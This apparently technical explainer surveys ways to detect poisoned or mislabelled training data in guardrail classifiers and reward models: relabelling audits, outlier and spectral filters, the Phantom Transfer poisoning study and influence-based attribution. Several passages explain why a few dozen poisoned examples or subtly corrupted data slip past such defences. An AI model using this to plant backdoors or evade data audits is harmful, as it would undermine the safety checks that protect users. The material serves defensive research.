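These percentages come from small samples. The researchers changed 22 of the 150 labels they checked in BeaverTails and 39 of the 270 in ToxicChat. With only 150 items, sampling error alone gives the BeaverTails rate a range of roughly 10% to 21%. They also balanced their samples across categories instead of drawing them purely at random, so the rates in the full datasets may be different.

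The audit may have missed errors, because people looked only at items where CourtGuard disagreed with the label. For the same reason, every change favoured CourtGuard, whose average accuracy across the datasets rose from 87% to 92% under the new labels. Suleymanov and colleagues add that many changes reflect a difference in policy rather than a mistake. For example, BeaverTails labels only the chatbot's response, while WildGuard labels the prompt and the response separately. A developer who merges public datasets and keeps their original labels therefore trains one classifier on conflicting policies.

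*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* introduced GuardZoo, a benchmark produced by a much larger relabelling effort. It combines 32,460 items from nine datasets, including BeaverTails, ToxicChat and WildGuardMix. Three models from different companies (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) each decided whether an item was safe and, if not, which of 15 categories it violated. They agreed completely on 20,133 items, and human annotators settled the other 12,327, or 38%. That 38% is not an error rate, because models could agree that an item was unsafe but disagree on the category. At a minute each, the disputed items would take people over 200 hours. If all three models make the same mistake on an item, the wrong label is kept.

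Other developers let a model overrule existing labels. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) describes how the company FutureAGI used Gemini 2.5 Pro to relabel 48,218 texts for its guardrail. The model changed 10,079 labels (20.9%), 9,738 of them from a violation to a pass. Avinash and colleagues had found that many of the original labels came from keyword matching, which tends to produce false alarms, and they checked samples of the model's changes. The new labels may well be better, but one model made all the changes and people reviewed only some of them. Anyone who could alter that model or its instructions could do a great deal of damage, so both belong in the version history.

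If 14% of the labels in a dataset of 33,000 were accidentally wrong, there would be about 4,600 accidental errors, and 32 deliberate ones would add less than 1%. A random sample of 500 would contain about 70 accidental errors and, on average, 0.5 deliberate ones. A reviewer who found a harmful request labelled as allowed would have little reason to suspect sabotage, since only about one wrong label in 145 would be deliberate. These figures are only an illustration, because a developer's own data may be cleaner than BeaverTails or ToxicChat.

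An auditor can correct a label without knowing why it is wrong. If relabelling fixed 80% of wrong labels, whether accidental or deliberate, about six of the 32 deliberate ones would remain, which may be too few to create a reliable backdoor. But someone who mislabels examples deliberately might choose ones that are hard to judge, so relabelling could fix fewer of them. It would not fix poisoned examples whose labels are correct. Relabelling also helps less with preference pairs, because there may be no written policy to settle disagreements between annotators.

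### Statistical filters

Relabelling considers each record separately, while statistical filters compare records with one another and look for ones that don't fit. Many start by turning each text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each text then corresponds to a point in a space with several hundred dimensions.

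The simplest approach is outlier detection. The filter computes the average position of all examples with the same label and flags the examples farthest from it. Isolation forest, a method from 2008, instead splits the data repeatedly at a random value of a randomly chosen coordinate until every example is alone. Unusual examples tend to be alone after only a few splits, so a low number of splits is suspicious.

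If an outlier filter flags 1% of 33,000 examples, it flags 330. Even if all 32 poisoned examples are among them, about nine in ten flagged examples are clean. Deleting all 330 could harm the classifier, because examples of rare languages and new kinds of jailbreak are unusual too, and the classifier needs to learn from them.

Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses a classifier trained on the suspect data to look for examples that contain a backdoor trigger. The auditor runs every training example through the classifier and records the activations, the numbers the network computes internally, from the last layer before the output. For each label, the auditor compresses these activations to a few dimensions and uses a clustering algorithm to divide the examples into two groups. A classifier with a backdoor may label ordinary requests as allowed because of what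 they say, and others because they contain the trigger. The two kinds of request would produce different activations, so the ones with the trigger might form a small, clearly separate group for the auditor to inspect.

This works best when the poisoned examples make up a substantial share of the examples with a given label. If half of the 33,000 examples are labeled "allowed", 32 poisoned ones are 0.2% of that half. An algorithm that has to make two groups will probably split the examples along a larger, harmless difference, such as the one between short questions and long documents.

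Tran and colleagues introduced spectral signatures in the same year. This method also starts from the activations of a trained classifier. Let $h_i$ be the activations for example $i$, and $\mu$ the average over all examples with the same label. The auditor subtracts $\mu$ from each $h_i$ and finds the direction $v$ in which the results vary most. Each example then gets the score

$$s_i = \big((h_i - \mu)\cdot v\big)^2$$

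If all the poisoned examples differ from the clean ones in the same way, that difference may be the largest source of variation. In that case, $v$ will point along it, and the poisoned examples will have the highest scores. The auditor therefore removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the classifier.

Small numbers of poisoned examples are hard to detect here too, as a rough calculation shows. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples lies at a distance $d$ from the rest, this adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$ to the variance in that direction. For the added variance to match that of the clean data in their most variable direction, $d$ must be about 3.3 times the clean data's standard deviation in that direction if 10% of the examples are poisoned, and about 22 times if 0.2% are. SPECTRE, a refinement from 2021, first rescales the data so that the clean examples vary about equally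 in every direction, which makes a small poisoned group easier to detect.

Activation clustering and spectral signatures, in their original form, need a trained model, as influence functions do. A developer can use them only after a trial training run, and must then train again on the filtered data.

### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven data-level defences, including these filters, and none reliably stopped the attack. The researchers fine-tuned four language models, including GPT-4.1, on about 52,000 short answers to everyday requests. The corrupted data looked harmless but made the models favour one of four arbitrarily chosen subjects: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. To measure this, they asked each model 50 versions of a question about its favourites and counted how often it named the chosen subject. Models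 trained on clean data almost never named it.

Some of the defences used information that no real defender would have. In these "oracle" versions, the researchers told a language-model judge exactly how the attack worked and what its subject was, or gave a word-frequency filter a clean copy of the data for comparison. They also trained a classifier on examples of the corrupted data. One of the eleven defences was a control that deleted a random 10% of the examples. The percentages below are how often GPT-4.1 mini named the chosen subject after each defence.

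| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion of 10% (control) | 66 | 78 | 59 | 36 |
| Word-frequency filter with a clean copy | 68 | 84 | 57 | 34 |
| Language-model judge told of the attack | 46 | 68 | 55 | 32 |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 32 | 24 | 22 | 52 |
| Isolation forest | 50 | 68 | 76 | 32 |
| Spectral signatures | 72 | 78 | 65 | 36 |
| Activation clustering | 56 | 64 | 49 | 30 |
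| SPECTRE | 56 | 82 | 57 | 36 |
| Classifier trained on corrupted examples | 34 | 56 | 0 | 36 |

With 50 questions per figure, differences of about ten points may be due to chance. The statistical filters did about as well as deleting examples at random. The specially trained classifier stopped the pro-Stalin attack but none of the others. Paraphrasing cut mentions of Reagan from 78% to 24%, which is more than the marginal effect Draganov and colleagues describe, but every attack still partly worked.

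The word-frequency filters and the judges could hardly distinguish corrupted examples from clean ones. They flagged at most 5.8% of the corrupted examples, and their basic versions flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of a clean dataset. On an ordinary backdoor dataset with a conspicuous trigger, however, the same two kinds of filter flagged every poisoned example, with false positive rates of 0% and 6%. They are still worth running because they take few resources to run and will catch a careless attacker.

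These results apply to guardrail classifiers only indirectly. Draganov and colleagues changed the sentiment of models that write text, and a classifier that outputs a single label might not pick up such a bias, or might pick it up without changing its decisions. They cite a 2022 paper by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, which showed that attackers can also get past data filters in simple classification tasks. Draganov and colleagues computed the embeddings for activation clustering and spectral signatures with a separate, general-purpose model. Both methods were originally designed to use the activations of the network trained on the suspect data, and might have worked better that way.

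The attack also needed far more corrupted data than the backdoors in guardrail classifiers. In the main experiments, every example in the dataset came from the corrupted source. A version with a trigger used 25,000 corrupted examples out of 50,000. When the researchers varied the mixture, success depended on the share of corrupted examples, not their number, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The experiments therefore don't show how well these filters would find 32 poisoned examples among 33,000. The examples looked harmless to the researchers, but they didn't formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything odd.

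An attacker who needs such a large share of the data has to control a major supplier or the model that generates most of the examples. The inventory would show how much of the dataset depends on that supplier or model. A developer could limit the risk by dividing the work among several unrelated suppliers, although this would not stop a backdoor that needs only a few dozen examples.

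## How attribution traces a decision to training examples

Suppose a guardrail classifier passes a request about counterfeit medicines that it should have blocked. For each training example, an auditor can ask how that decision would have changed without it. The auditor would then inspect the examples whose removal would have made the classifier more likely to block the request. Unlike a statistical filter, attribution starts from a known error, so it can point to an example that looks ordinary and has a correct label.

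### Training again without one example

The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining. The auditor retrains the classifier without one example, records its output on the missed request, and repeats this for every example. If each run took an hour, one machine would need almost four years to test 33,000 examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) add in their survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, that even the random seed of a training run can significantly change an example's measured effect. The auditor would therefore have to repeat each run several times to separate the effect of one deletion from chance.

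Even a perfect leave-one-out result can mislead. If 32 nearly identical poisoned examples created a fault, a classifier trained without one of them still learns from the other 31 and probably behaves as before, so each of the 32 seems harmless. Deleting examples in groups would avoid this, but 33,000 examples form about 544 million pairs, and nobody knows beforehand which examples belong together.

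Another approach is to train models on many random subsets of the data, then fit a score for each example so that the scores predict how the output changes from subset to subset. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) reports that these scores are accurate but may require training tens or even hundreds of thousands of models. Most practical methods therefore train only one or a few models and use calculus to estimate how changes to the training data would affect the output.

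### Reweighting one example

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s to find observations with an unusually large effect on a regression, often in datasets with a few dozen entries. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the technique to modern machine learning. They calculate what would happen if an example counted very slightly more in training, instead of deleting it.

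Let $\theta$ stand for all the model's parameters and $L_i(\theta)$ for the loss on example $i$ out of $n$. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss:

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} L_j(\theta)$$

If example $i$ gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$, the minimum moves to new parameters $\hat\theta_\epsilon$, which minimise $R(\theta) + \epsilon L_i(\theta)$. The gradient, written $\nabla$, is the list of slopes with respect to each parameter. At a minimum all the slopes are zero, so

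$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla L_i(\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

This equation holds for every small $\epsilon$, so the derivative of its left side with respect to $\epsilon$ is also zero. At $\epsilon = 0$, that gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L_i(\hat\theta) = 0 \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L_i(\hat\theta)$$

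$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$ at $\hat\theta$, and $H^{-1}$ is its inverse. The minus sign appears because the gradient points in the direction that increases the loss on example $i$, and giving the example extra weight moves the parameters the opposite way. The Hessian describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. The parameters move only a little in directions where the loss curves sharply, because even a small move would noticeably increase the loss on other examples, and they move much further where it is nearly flat.

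The auditor is interested in a decision, not in the parameters themselves, so the last step is to multiply by the gradient of the behaviour measure $B(\theta)$:

$$I_i = \frac{dB}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla B(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L_i(\hat\theta)$$

In the average loss, each example has a weight of $1/n$, so deleting example $i$ is the same as setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. The estimated change in $B$ after the deletion is $-I_i/n$. If $B$ is the classifier's score for "allowed" on the missed request, a positive $I_i$ means the example made the classifier more likely to allow it. Papers differ in their sign conventions, and some report the effect of removing an example instead of adding weight to it. An auditor who overlooks this could inspect the examples that did most to prevent the error.

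Attribution requires one trained model. The auditor computes $H^{-1}\nabla B$ once for the missed request, then takes the dot product of that vector with each training example's gradient.

Koh and Liang illustrated the method with a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. Its 20,000 training records included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. The researchers removed 20 children who had not returned, so three of the remaining four had returned, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. The model's coefficients did not clearly reveal the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child. But when the researchers calculated how much each training record influenced the prediction for one misjudged child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the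 next most influential patients.

The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth enough to have second derivatives. It also assumes that training has reached a minimum, so that the slopes are zero, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there, so that $H$ can be inverted. Finally, the change in weight must be small, because the formula is a linear approximation around the current model.

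Large neural networks generally don't meet the second condition, since developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to replace $H$ with $G + \lambda I$. Here $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that has no downward curvature, and the damping term $\lambda I$ adds a little upward curvature in every direction. Koh and Liang also used damping, on a digit-recognition network that had not finished training, and their estimates correlated at 0.86 with the results of retraining. That network had only 2,616 parameters, so the result is weak evidence about a guardrail with billions.

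### A model that predicts the mean

A one-parameter model shows how large the error from the third assumption can be. Suppose the training data are nine scores of 0 and one of 1, and the model predicts the same number $\theta$ for every input. With the loss $L_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x_i)^2$, the best prediction is the mean, 0.1. Let the behaviour measure $B$ be the prediction itself, so $\nabla B = 1$.

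Deleting the 1 lowers the mean from 0.1 to 0, a change of −0.10. In the influence estimate, $H$ is the second derivative of the average loss, which is 1. The gradient of the loss on the 1 is $0.1 - 1 = -0.9$, so $I_i = 0.9$ and the estimated change is $-0.9/10 = -0.09$. The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of all ten scores, but only nine are left after the deletion. Multiplying by 10/9 gives exactly −0.10.

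With two 1s and eight 0s, the mean is 0.2, and deleting both 1s changes it by −0.20. Each 1 has a gradient of −0.8 and an estimated effect of −0.08, so the two estimates add up to −0.16. The shortfall is 20%, up from 10% with one 1. With five 1s, the estimates add up to −0.25, but the actual change is −0.50. Better approximations for single examples wouldn't eliminate the shortfall, because even exact leave-one-out effects add up to too little. With two 1s, deleting either one alone changes the mean by −0.089, for a total of only −0.18.

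Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, derived a more general rule for linear classifiers. If the auditor removes $k$ identical copies of an example,

$$\text{actual effect} \approx \frac{\text{sum of the } k \text{ estimates}}{1 - k\,c}$$

where $c$ is the share of the curvature in the example's own direction that one copy supplies. With ten scores, $c$ is 1/10. The rule is exact for a squared loss like the one above.

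This error may not be negligible, even though 32 poisoned examples make up only 0.1% of a dataset of 33,000. $c$ depends on how many other examples affect the same part of the model, and very few clean examples contain a trigger. Suppose one parameter controls the response to the trigger, and only the 32 poisoned examples affect it, each pulling it towards 1. Regularisation, a penalty that keeps parameters small, pulls it towards 0 as strongly as one example would. Training then sets the parameter to 32/33, or about 0.97.

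Removing all 32 examples would return the parameter to 0, but the influence estimate for each is only about −0.0009. Together the estimates add up to −0.03, about a thirtieth of the actual change. Leave-one-out retraining would do no better, because removing one example only lowers the parameter to 31/32. In this simple model, the poisoned examples would still rank first because no clean example affects the parameter. In a real classifier, thousands of clean examples would affect the output slightly through other parameters, and the poisoned examples' tiny scores could be hard to distinguish from theirs.

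On ordinary data, attribution estimates often put groups of training examples in roughly the right order even when the sizes of the estimated effects are wrong. Koh and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on five datasets and removed groups of related examples, 1,700 groups per dataset, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the data. The estimated effects of removing the groups were mostly too small, but their rank correlation with the actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99. They found no general reason why the correlation had to be high, and they built artificial datasets on which the estimates for some groups had the wrong sign.

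### Choosing the behaviour measure

For a guardrail classifier that missed a harmful request, a natural behaviour measure is the score of the wrong label. With $p$ for the estimated probability that the request is disallowed, this is the log-odds of "allowed":

$$B = \log\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The influence formula becomes easier to read if the classifier is a logistic regression on top of a fixed language model. The language model turns the missed request into a list of numbers $x$ and training example $i$ into a list $x_i$. The example has the label $y_i$, which is 1 for disallowed and 0 for allowed, and the classifier gives it the probability $p_i$. Then

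$$I_i = (p_i - y_i)\; x^{\top} H^{-1} x_i$$

The first part measures how far the classifier's output is from the example's label, and in which direction. The second part measures how similar the training example is to the missed request, adjusted for curvature. If someone relabels a similar harmful request with $p_i = 0.95$ as allowed, the first part changes from −0.05, a slight push towards blocking the missed request, to +0.95, a push 19 times as strong towards allowing it.

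If the classifier has since memorized the wrong label, $p_i$ might be only 0.02. The first part then shrinks to 0.02, and the example can fall far down the ranking unless the curvature adjustment compensates. A poisoned example may therefore be harder to find once the model has fully learned it.

To trace a false alarm, the auditor uses the log-odds of "disallowed" instead. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses a closely related measure for text classifiers, the loss on the label the model predicted. Neither measure requires a trusted set, but somebody has to know the decision was wrong.

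For a reward model, Min and colleagues use the preference loss, which is the Bradley-Terry loss summed over a trusted set of pairs. They use this loss because a reward model has no labels such as "allowed" whose score the auditor could trace. A training pair with a positive $I_i$ raises the loss, making the reward model disagree more with the trusted labels. The choice of trusted pairs determines which faults an auditor can find. To look for labellers who favour long answers, Min and colleagues assembled 2,629 pairs in which the preferred response was helpful and short. To look for a preference for flattery, they used 171 pairs in which the preferred response was helpful and objective.

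A trusted set of ordinary pairs would probably reveal little about a backdoor. Rando and Tramèr's corrupted reward model was as accurate as a clean one on prompts without the trigger, so the poisoned pairs can't have raised the loss on those prompts much. The auditor needs at least one input that produces the fault, and finding one is a separate problem.

Two behaviour measures can rank the same training examples differently even if the auditor calculates every effect exactly. Suppose a trusted set contains two harmful requests. The classifier misses the first, giving it a 0.02 probability of being disallowed, and gives the second a probability of 0.98. Training example A raises the log-odds of "disallowed" by 0.1 on the first request only, and training example B raises them by 0.3 on the second request only. If the auditor adds up log-odds, B is three times as helpful as A. If the auditor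 adds up losses, A lowers the total by 0.098 and B by only 0.005, because the classifier was already almost certain about the second request.

Both rankings are correct. The sum of losses gives most weight to requests that the classifier gets wrong, while the sum of log-odds treats all requests alike. The loss is the better choice here for an auditor investigating missed requests. With a single input and only two labels, both measures produce the same order, because the loss falls whenever the log-odds of the correct label rise.

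The problem comes back if a classifier chooses among many categories, as some guardrails do. Each category has a logit, a raw score that the model turns into a probability. A training example might raise the correct category's logit by 0.2 and a rival category's by 0.5. The example would count as helpful if we measured only the correct category's logit, even though it is harmful when we measure the gap between the two, which shifts by 0.3 in the rival's favor.

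*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this with an image classifier simple enough to compute the effects exactly. Ranking examples by their effect on the logit, or on the gap to the strongest rival, gave significantly different orders from ranking them by their effect on the loss. Removing an example and giving it extra weight also led to different rankings. When two attribution methods disagree, one of them may be inaccurate, or they may be measuring different effects.

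When a guardrail explains its verdict, an auditor who uses the average loss over its whole output will mostly find training examples that shaped the wording of the explanation. If the classifier writes 200 tokens and only one of them is the verdict, the verdict supplies 1/200 of the terms in that average. The score of the verdict token alone is a better measure of a wrong decision.

### What the practical methods keep and drop

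The influence formula combines the gradient of the behaviour measure, the inverse Hessian and the gradient of each training example's loss. The inverse Hessian is the hardest to compute. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its part of the Hessian has about 280 trillion entries. No practical method for language models constructs this matrix in full, and many methods also compress the gradients.

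LiSSA, an algorithm from 2017, keeps the full formula and approximates $H^{-1}\nabla B$ step by step. Each step multiplies the Hessian by a list of numbers, which a computer can do without storing the Hessian. Zhu and Cangelosi note that a step takes at least as much computation as a gradient and that an accurate answer often takes thousands of steps. EK-FAC, another approximation, leaves out interactions between layers and describes each layer's curvature with two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For the layer above, each of these matrices has about 17 million entries.

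DataInf also keeps the curvature but reverses the order of two operations. An exact calculation averages the curvature from all the training examples and then inverts the result. DataInf inverts each example's contribution separately and then averages the inverses. With $v_j$ for the gradient of example $j$ and $\lambda$ for the damping, Min and colleagues give the formula as

$$H^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(I - \frac{v_j v_j^{\top}}{\lambda + v_j^{\top}v_j}\right)$$

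Averaging the inverses of the examples' curvatures, instead of inverting the average curvature, leaves only dot products between gradients. These are easy to compute, but the change introduces an error. If two examples have curvatures of 1 and 3 in some direction, the inverse of their average is 0.5, while the average of their inverses is about 0.67.

DataInf needs every training example's gradient. Min and colleagues trained only a small set of parameters added to their reward models, but each gradient still took up 160 megabytes. They compressed each one to 256 kilobytes by shuffling its entries, applying a random projection and adding up the results in about 65,000 bins. The compression roughly preserves the dot products that DataInf uses.

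Gradient similarity drops the Hessian and scores an example by $-\nabla B^{\top}\nabla L_i$. Up to a constant factor, this estimates how $B$ would change if the model took one more small training step on that example. The score still depends on the example's label, which affects $\nabla L_i$, but it ignores how the other examples limit the parameters' movement. When Koh and Liang left out the Hessian for a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image with the same label as the test image seemed helpful and every other image seemed harmful. With the Hessian included, many of the harmful images turned out to have the same label as the test image.

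TracIn adds up gradient similarities over the course of training. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from the fact that a training step on example $i$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L_i$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To a first approximation, that step lowers the loss on a test input by $\eta\,\nabla L_i\cdot\nabla L_{\text{test}}$. Repeating the calculation at several checkpoints $\theta_t$, which are copies of the model saved during training, gives

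$$\text{TracIn}_i = \sum_{t} \eta_t\, \nabla L_i(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{test}}(\theta_t)$$

To trace a missed request, the auditor can compute the test loss against the wrong label, "allowed". The examples with high scores are then the ones that led the classifier to allow the request.

TracIn doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. Unlike leave-one-out retraining, it measures how much each example contributed during the actual training run. If 32 near-copies created a fault, TracIn credits each one for its own training steps, whether or not the other 31 would have been enough to create the fault. A mislabeled example that the finished model has memorized may still have had a large gradient at an early checkpoint. For this reason, Garima and colleagues recommend choosing checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling steadily, and they warn that scores from the final model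 alone can be noisy. A developer who kept only the finished model therefore can't use TracIn as intended. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that relying on a few selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

TRAK treats the trained network as if it were linear near its final parameters. The network then behaves like a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients, and the auditor can use a formula much like the one for the simple guardrail above. A random matrix first compresses each gradient from millions or billions of numbers to a list $\varphi_i$ of $k$ numbers. With $\Phi$ for the table of all these lists, $\varphi$ for the compressed gradient of the input being traced, and $q_i$ for the probability that the model gives to example $i$'s own label, the score is

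$$\tau_i = \varphi^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\varphi_i\,(1 - q_i)$$

The matrix $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ replaces the Hessian and has only $k \times k$ entries. Park and colleagues average the scores over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data. Averaging reduces differences caused by the random seed and helps with duplicates, because some models will have been trained on only a few of the copies.

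Random projection approximately preserves dot products, but it can remove too much information. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), a theoretical analysis, compares examples that affect an output with examples unrelated to it. When the projection reduces $d$ dimensions to $k$, the influential examples' scores can shrink by a factor of about $k/d$, while the unrelated examples' scores shrink by only about $\sqrt{k/d}$. If $k$ is a hundredth of $d$, the influential scores become 100 times smaller and the unrelated ones 10 times smaller, so the ratio between them falls tenfold. Below a certain $k$, the influential examples no longer stand out from the unrelated ones.

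A larger $k$ requires more storage, and low-rank methods try to reduce that requirement. The gradient of one layer is a matrix, and Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, rely on the observation that a few columns and rows often describe such a matrix fairly well. After a random projection to a $d_2 \times d_1$ matrix $M_i$, they store it as a product of two thin matrices:

$$M_i \approx u_i v_i^{\top}$$

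If $u_i$ and $v_i$ have $c$ columns each, this takes $c(d_1 + d_2)$ numbers per layer instead of $d_1 d_2$. With $d_1 = d_2 = 32$ and $c = 1$, that is 64 numbers instead of 1,024. The researchers found it better to use the saved space for a larger projection than for more columns. LoRIF keeps the curvature adjustment, but only in the directions where the training gradients vary most.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, simplify LoRIF further by dropping the curvature adjustment and computing gradients only for the network's last four blocks of layers. They correctly argue that an auditor removing the worst examples needs only their order, not an accurate estimate of each effect. But Koh and Liang's experiment with 1s and 7s shows that dropping the curvature can also change the order. Reddy and colleagues chose the number of blocks by testing on mathematics questions,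 and a different number might suit safety data better.

Representation-based tracing avoids parameter gradients and works with hidden states, the lists of numbers that a language model computes for each token as it reads. The simplest version ranks training examples by how closely their hidden states resemble those of the missed request. It ignores the labels, so a harmful request with the correct label and a copy with a flipped label get the same score. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, restore this information in a method called RepT. For each example they join two lists into a signature $s$: the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the response. The score is the cosine similarity of two signatures:

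$$\text{score}_i = \cos(s_i, s)$$

RepT chooses the layer by running a small probing set of inputs through the model and finding where hidden states differ most from one layer to the next. It suits a guardrail whose first token is its verdict, and would presumably work less well for one that outputs an explanation first. A high score shows that two examples are similar in their input and in how the model's answer would have to change. It doesn't estimate how the model would behave without the training example.

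The table compares what each method requires. "Optional" means an auditor needs a trusted set only if the behaviour measure uses one, as the preference loss for reward models does.

| Method | Models or checkpoints | Training labels | Trusted set | Storage per training example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | A new model for every example | Yes | Optional | None |
| LiSSA or EK-FAC | Final model | Yes | Optional | None, if the auditor recomputes gradients |
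| DataInf | Final model | Yes | Optional | One gradient, usually compressed |
| Gradient similarity | Final model | Yes | Optional | One gradient |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints | Yes | Optional | One gradient per checkpoint |
| TRAK | Several models trained on parts of the data | Yes | Optional | $k$ numbers per model |
| LoRIF | Final model | Yes | Optional | $c(d_1+d_2)$ numbers per layer |
| Hidden-state similarity | Final model | No | Optional | One hidden state |
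| RepT | Final model | Yes | Small probing set to choose the layer | One hidden state and one gradient of the same size |

How well a behaviour measure works also depends on the attribution method. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* reports a search for wrong labels in an image dataset, in which replacing the loss with the correct label's logit raised TracIn's AUPRC from 0.35 to 0.60 but lowered LiSSA's from 0.54 to 0.42. An auditor therefore has to test the method and measure together, ideally on a copy of the dataset with a few known errors added.

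## Tests in which attribution had to find corrupted examples

To test an attribution method, researchers usually add known errors to a dataset, train a model on it and check how high the method ranks the errors. Most of the tests below used models that write text, but one used a reward model and another a guardrail for video. The results range from nearly perfect to no better than guessing and depend heavily on what the auditor already knew about the fault.

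### Biased labels in a reward model's data

Min and colleagues planted two kinds of bias in Anthropic's public preference data on helpfulness. In one set of 15,000 pairs, they flipped 6.56% of the labels (984 pairs) to favour the longer response. In another set of 15,000, they flipped 4.17% (about 625 pairs) to favour the more flattering response. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each set, then used the two trusted sets described earlier (2,629 pairs that favour short responses and 171 that favour objective ones) to rank the training pairs by their influence on the preference loss.

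Influence reached an AUC of 0.80 for the length bias and 0.711 for the flattery bias. Four simpler statistical scores, based on the reward model's uncertainty or on distance from the trusted pairs, reached only 0.53 to 0.62. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, asked to pick the more helpful response in each pair, also caught fewer flipped labels than influence did at the same false positive rate. Both models date from 2024, and current ones might do much better.

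The AUPRC is less encouraging, at 0.237 for length and 0.121 for flattery, when guessing would score 0.066 and 0.042. To catch 80% of the length-biased flips, an auditor would also flag 34% of the clean pairs and would have to read about 5,500 pairs, six in seven of them clean. Catching 80% of the flattery flips would mean reading more than half the dataset.

Some of those false positives were probably real mistakes, because the original labels contain errors too. Min and colleagues repeated the search on the original data, without flipping any labels. Four annotators, two of whom co-wrote the paper, judged pairs without seeing the labels. They disagreed with the label on 47 of the 100 pairs that ranked highest for length bias, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. For flattery, the figures were 55 and 33. Finding accidental errors helps a developer who wants cleaner data, but those errors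 also make sabotage harder to find. If 13% of 15,000 labels are wrong by accident, about 1,950 accidental errors could rank near the top of the list alongside the deliberate ones.

The choice of trusted pairs affected the results much more than the number of pairs did. When the researchers replaced the 2,629 trusted pairs with 145 from HelpSteer2, a dataset with different kinds of prompts and responses from a newer model, the AUC for length fell from 0.80 to 0.620. When they used trusted pairs whose preferred response was the longer one, it fell to 0.202, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. An auditor whose trusted labels shared the labellers' bias would tend to keep the corrupted pairs and throw out good ones. About 50 trusted pairs were enough for length and 100 for flattery.

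A trusted set of short responses also reveals what the fault is. An auditor who already suspected a length bias could flag every pair whose preferred response was longer. That rule would flag all the flipped pairs and roughly 60% to 70% of the clean ones, for an AUC of about 0.65 to 0.7. Influence beat this rule by a smaller margin than it beat the statistical scores.

In a search of 100,000 pairs, computing and compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours, and calculating the influence scores took another 92 seconds. DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours and was about equally accurate. The compressed gradients fit in 24 gigabytes, so an auditor can keep them and use another trusted set to check for a different suspected bias with little extra computation.

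Min and colleagues also reversed the labels of the highest-ranked pairs and retrained the reward model. Reversing as many labels as they had originally flipped raised its accuracy on the short-response pairs from 49.9% to 59.4%, slightly above the 58.5% of a model trained on the original data. Reversing 50% more labels than that raised it to 64.1%. But they had used these same pairs to choose which labels to reverse, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. Accuracy on pairs whose preferred response was longer fell from 44.9% to 38.1%. Across both kinds of pair, even the model trained on the original data was right only about 49% of the time, no better than chance. The flattery experiment is more convincing because accuracy across both kinds of pair rose from about 64% to 70%, although it had only 321 test pairs.

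In another simulation, the researchers looked for a labeller's mistaken priorities rather than individual bad labels. A simulated non-expert labelled 8,218 pairs, giving the wrong weight to qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Its labels matched a simulated expert's on 73% of the pairs. The researchers used influence on 432 expert-labelled pairs to estimate better weights, which raised agreement by about 16 percentage points. A developer might use this method to correct a contractor who has misunderstood the instructions, though real labellers are unlikely to follow a fixed formula.

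### Labelling errors in a video guardrail's data

The one test on a guardrail used errors that were already in the data rather than planted ones. The dataset, SafeWatch, contains 2 million videos that AI models labelled for a safety policy, and about 6% of it is public. In *SAFELENS*, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) looked through a random selection and found several wrong labels, such as a "safe" label on a video that made unverified medical claims.

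They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on the public videos and scored each video with a simple form of TracIn that uses only the finished model. Their trusted set had 644 videos. They kept a training video only if, on average, it helped the model with trusted videos of the same category and did no harm across all categories. The filter removed roughly 60% of the public data, leaving 48,337 videos. It removed 27% of the videos labelled as illegal activities and 80% of those labelled as violence.

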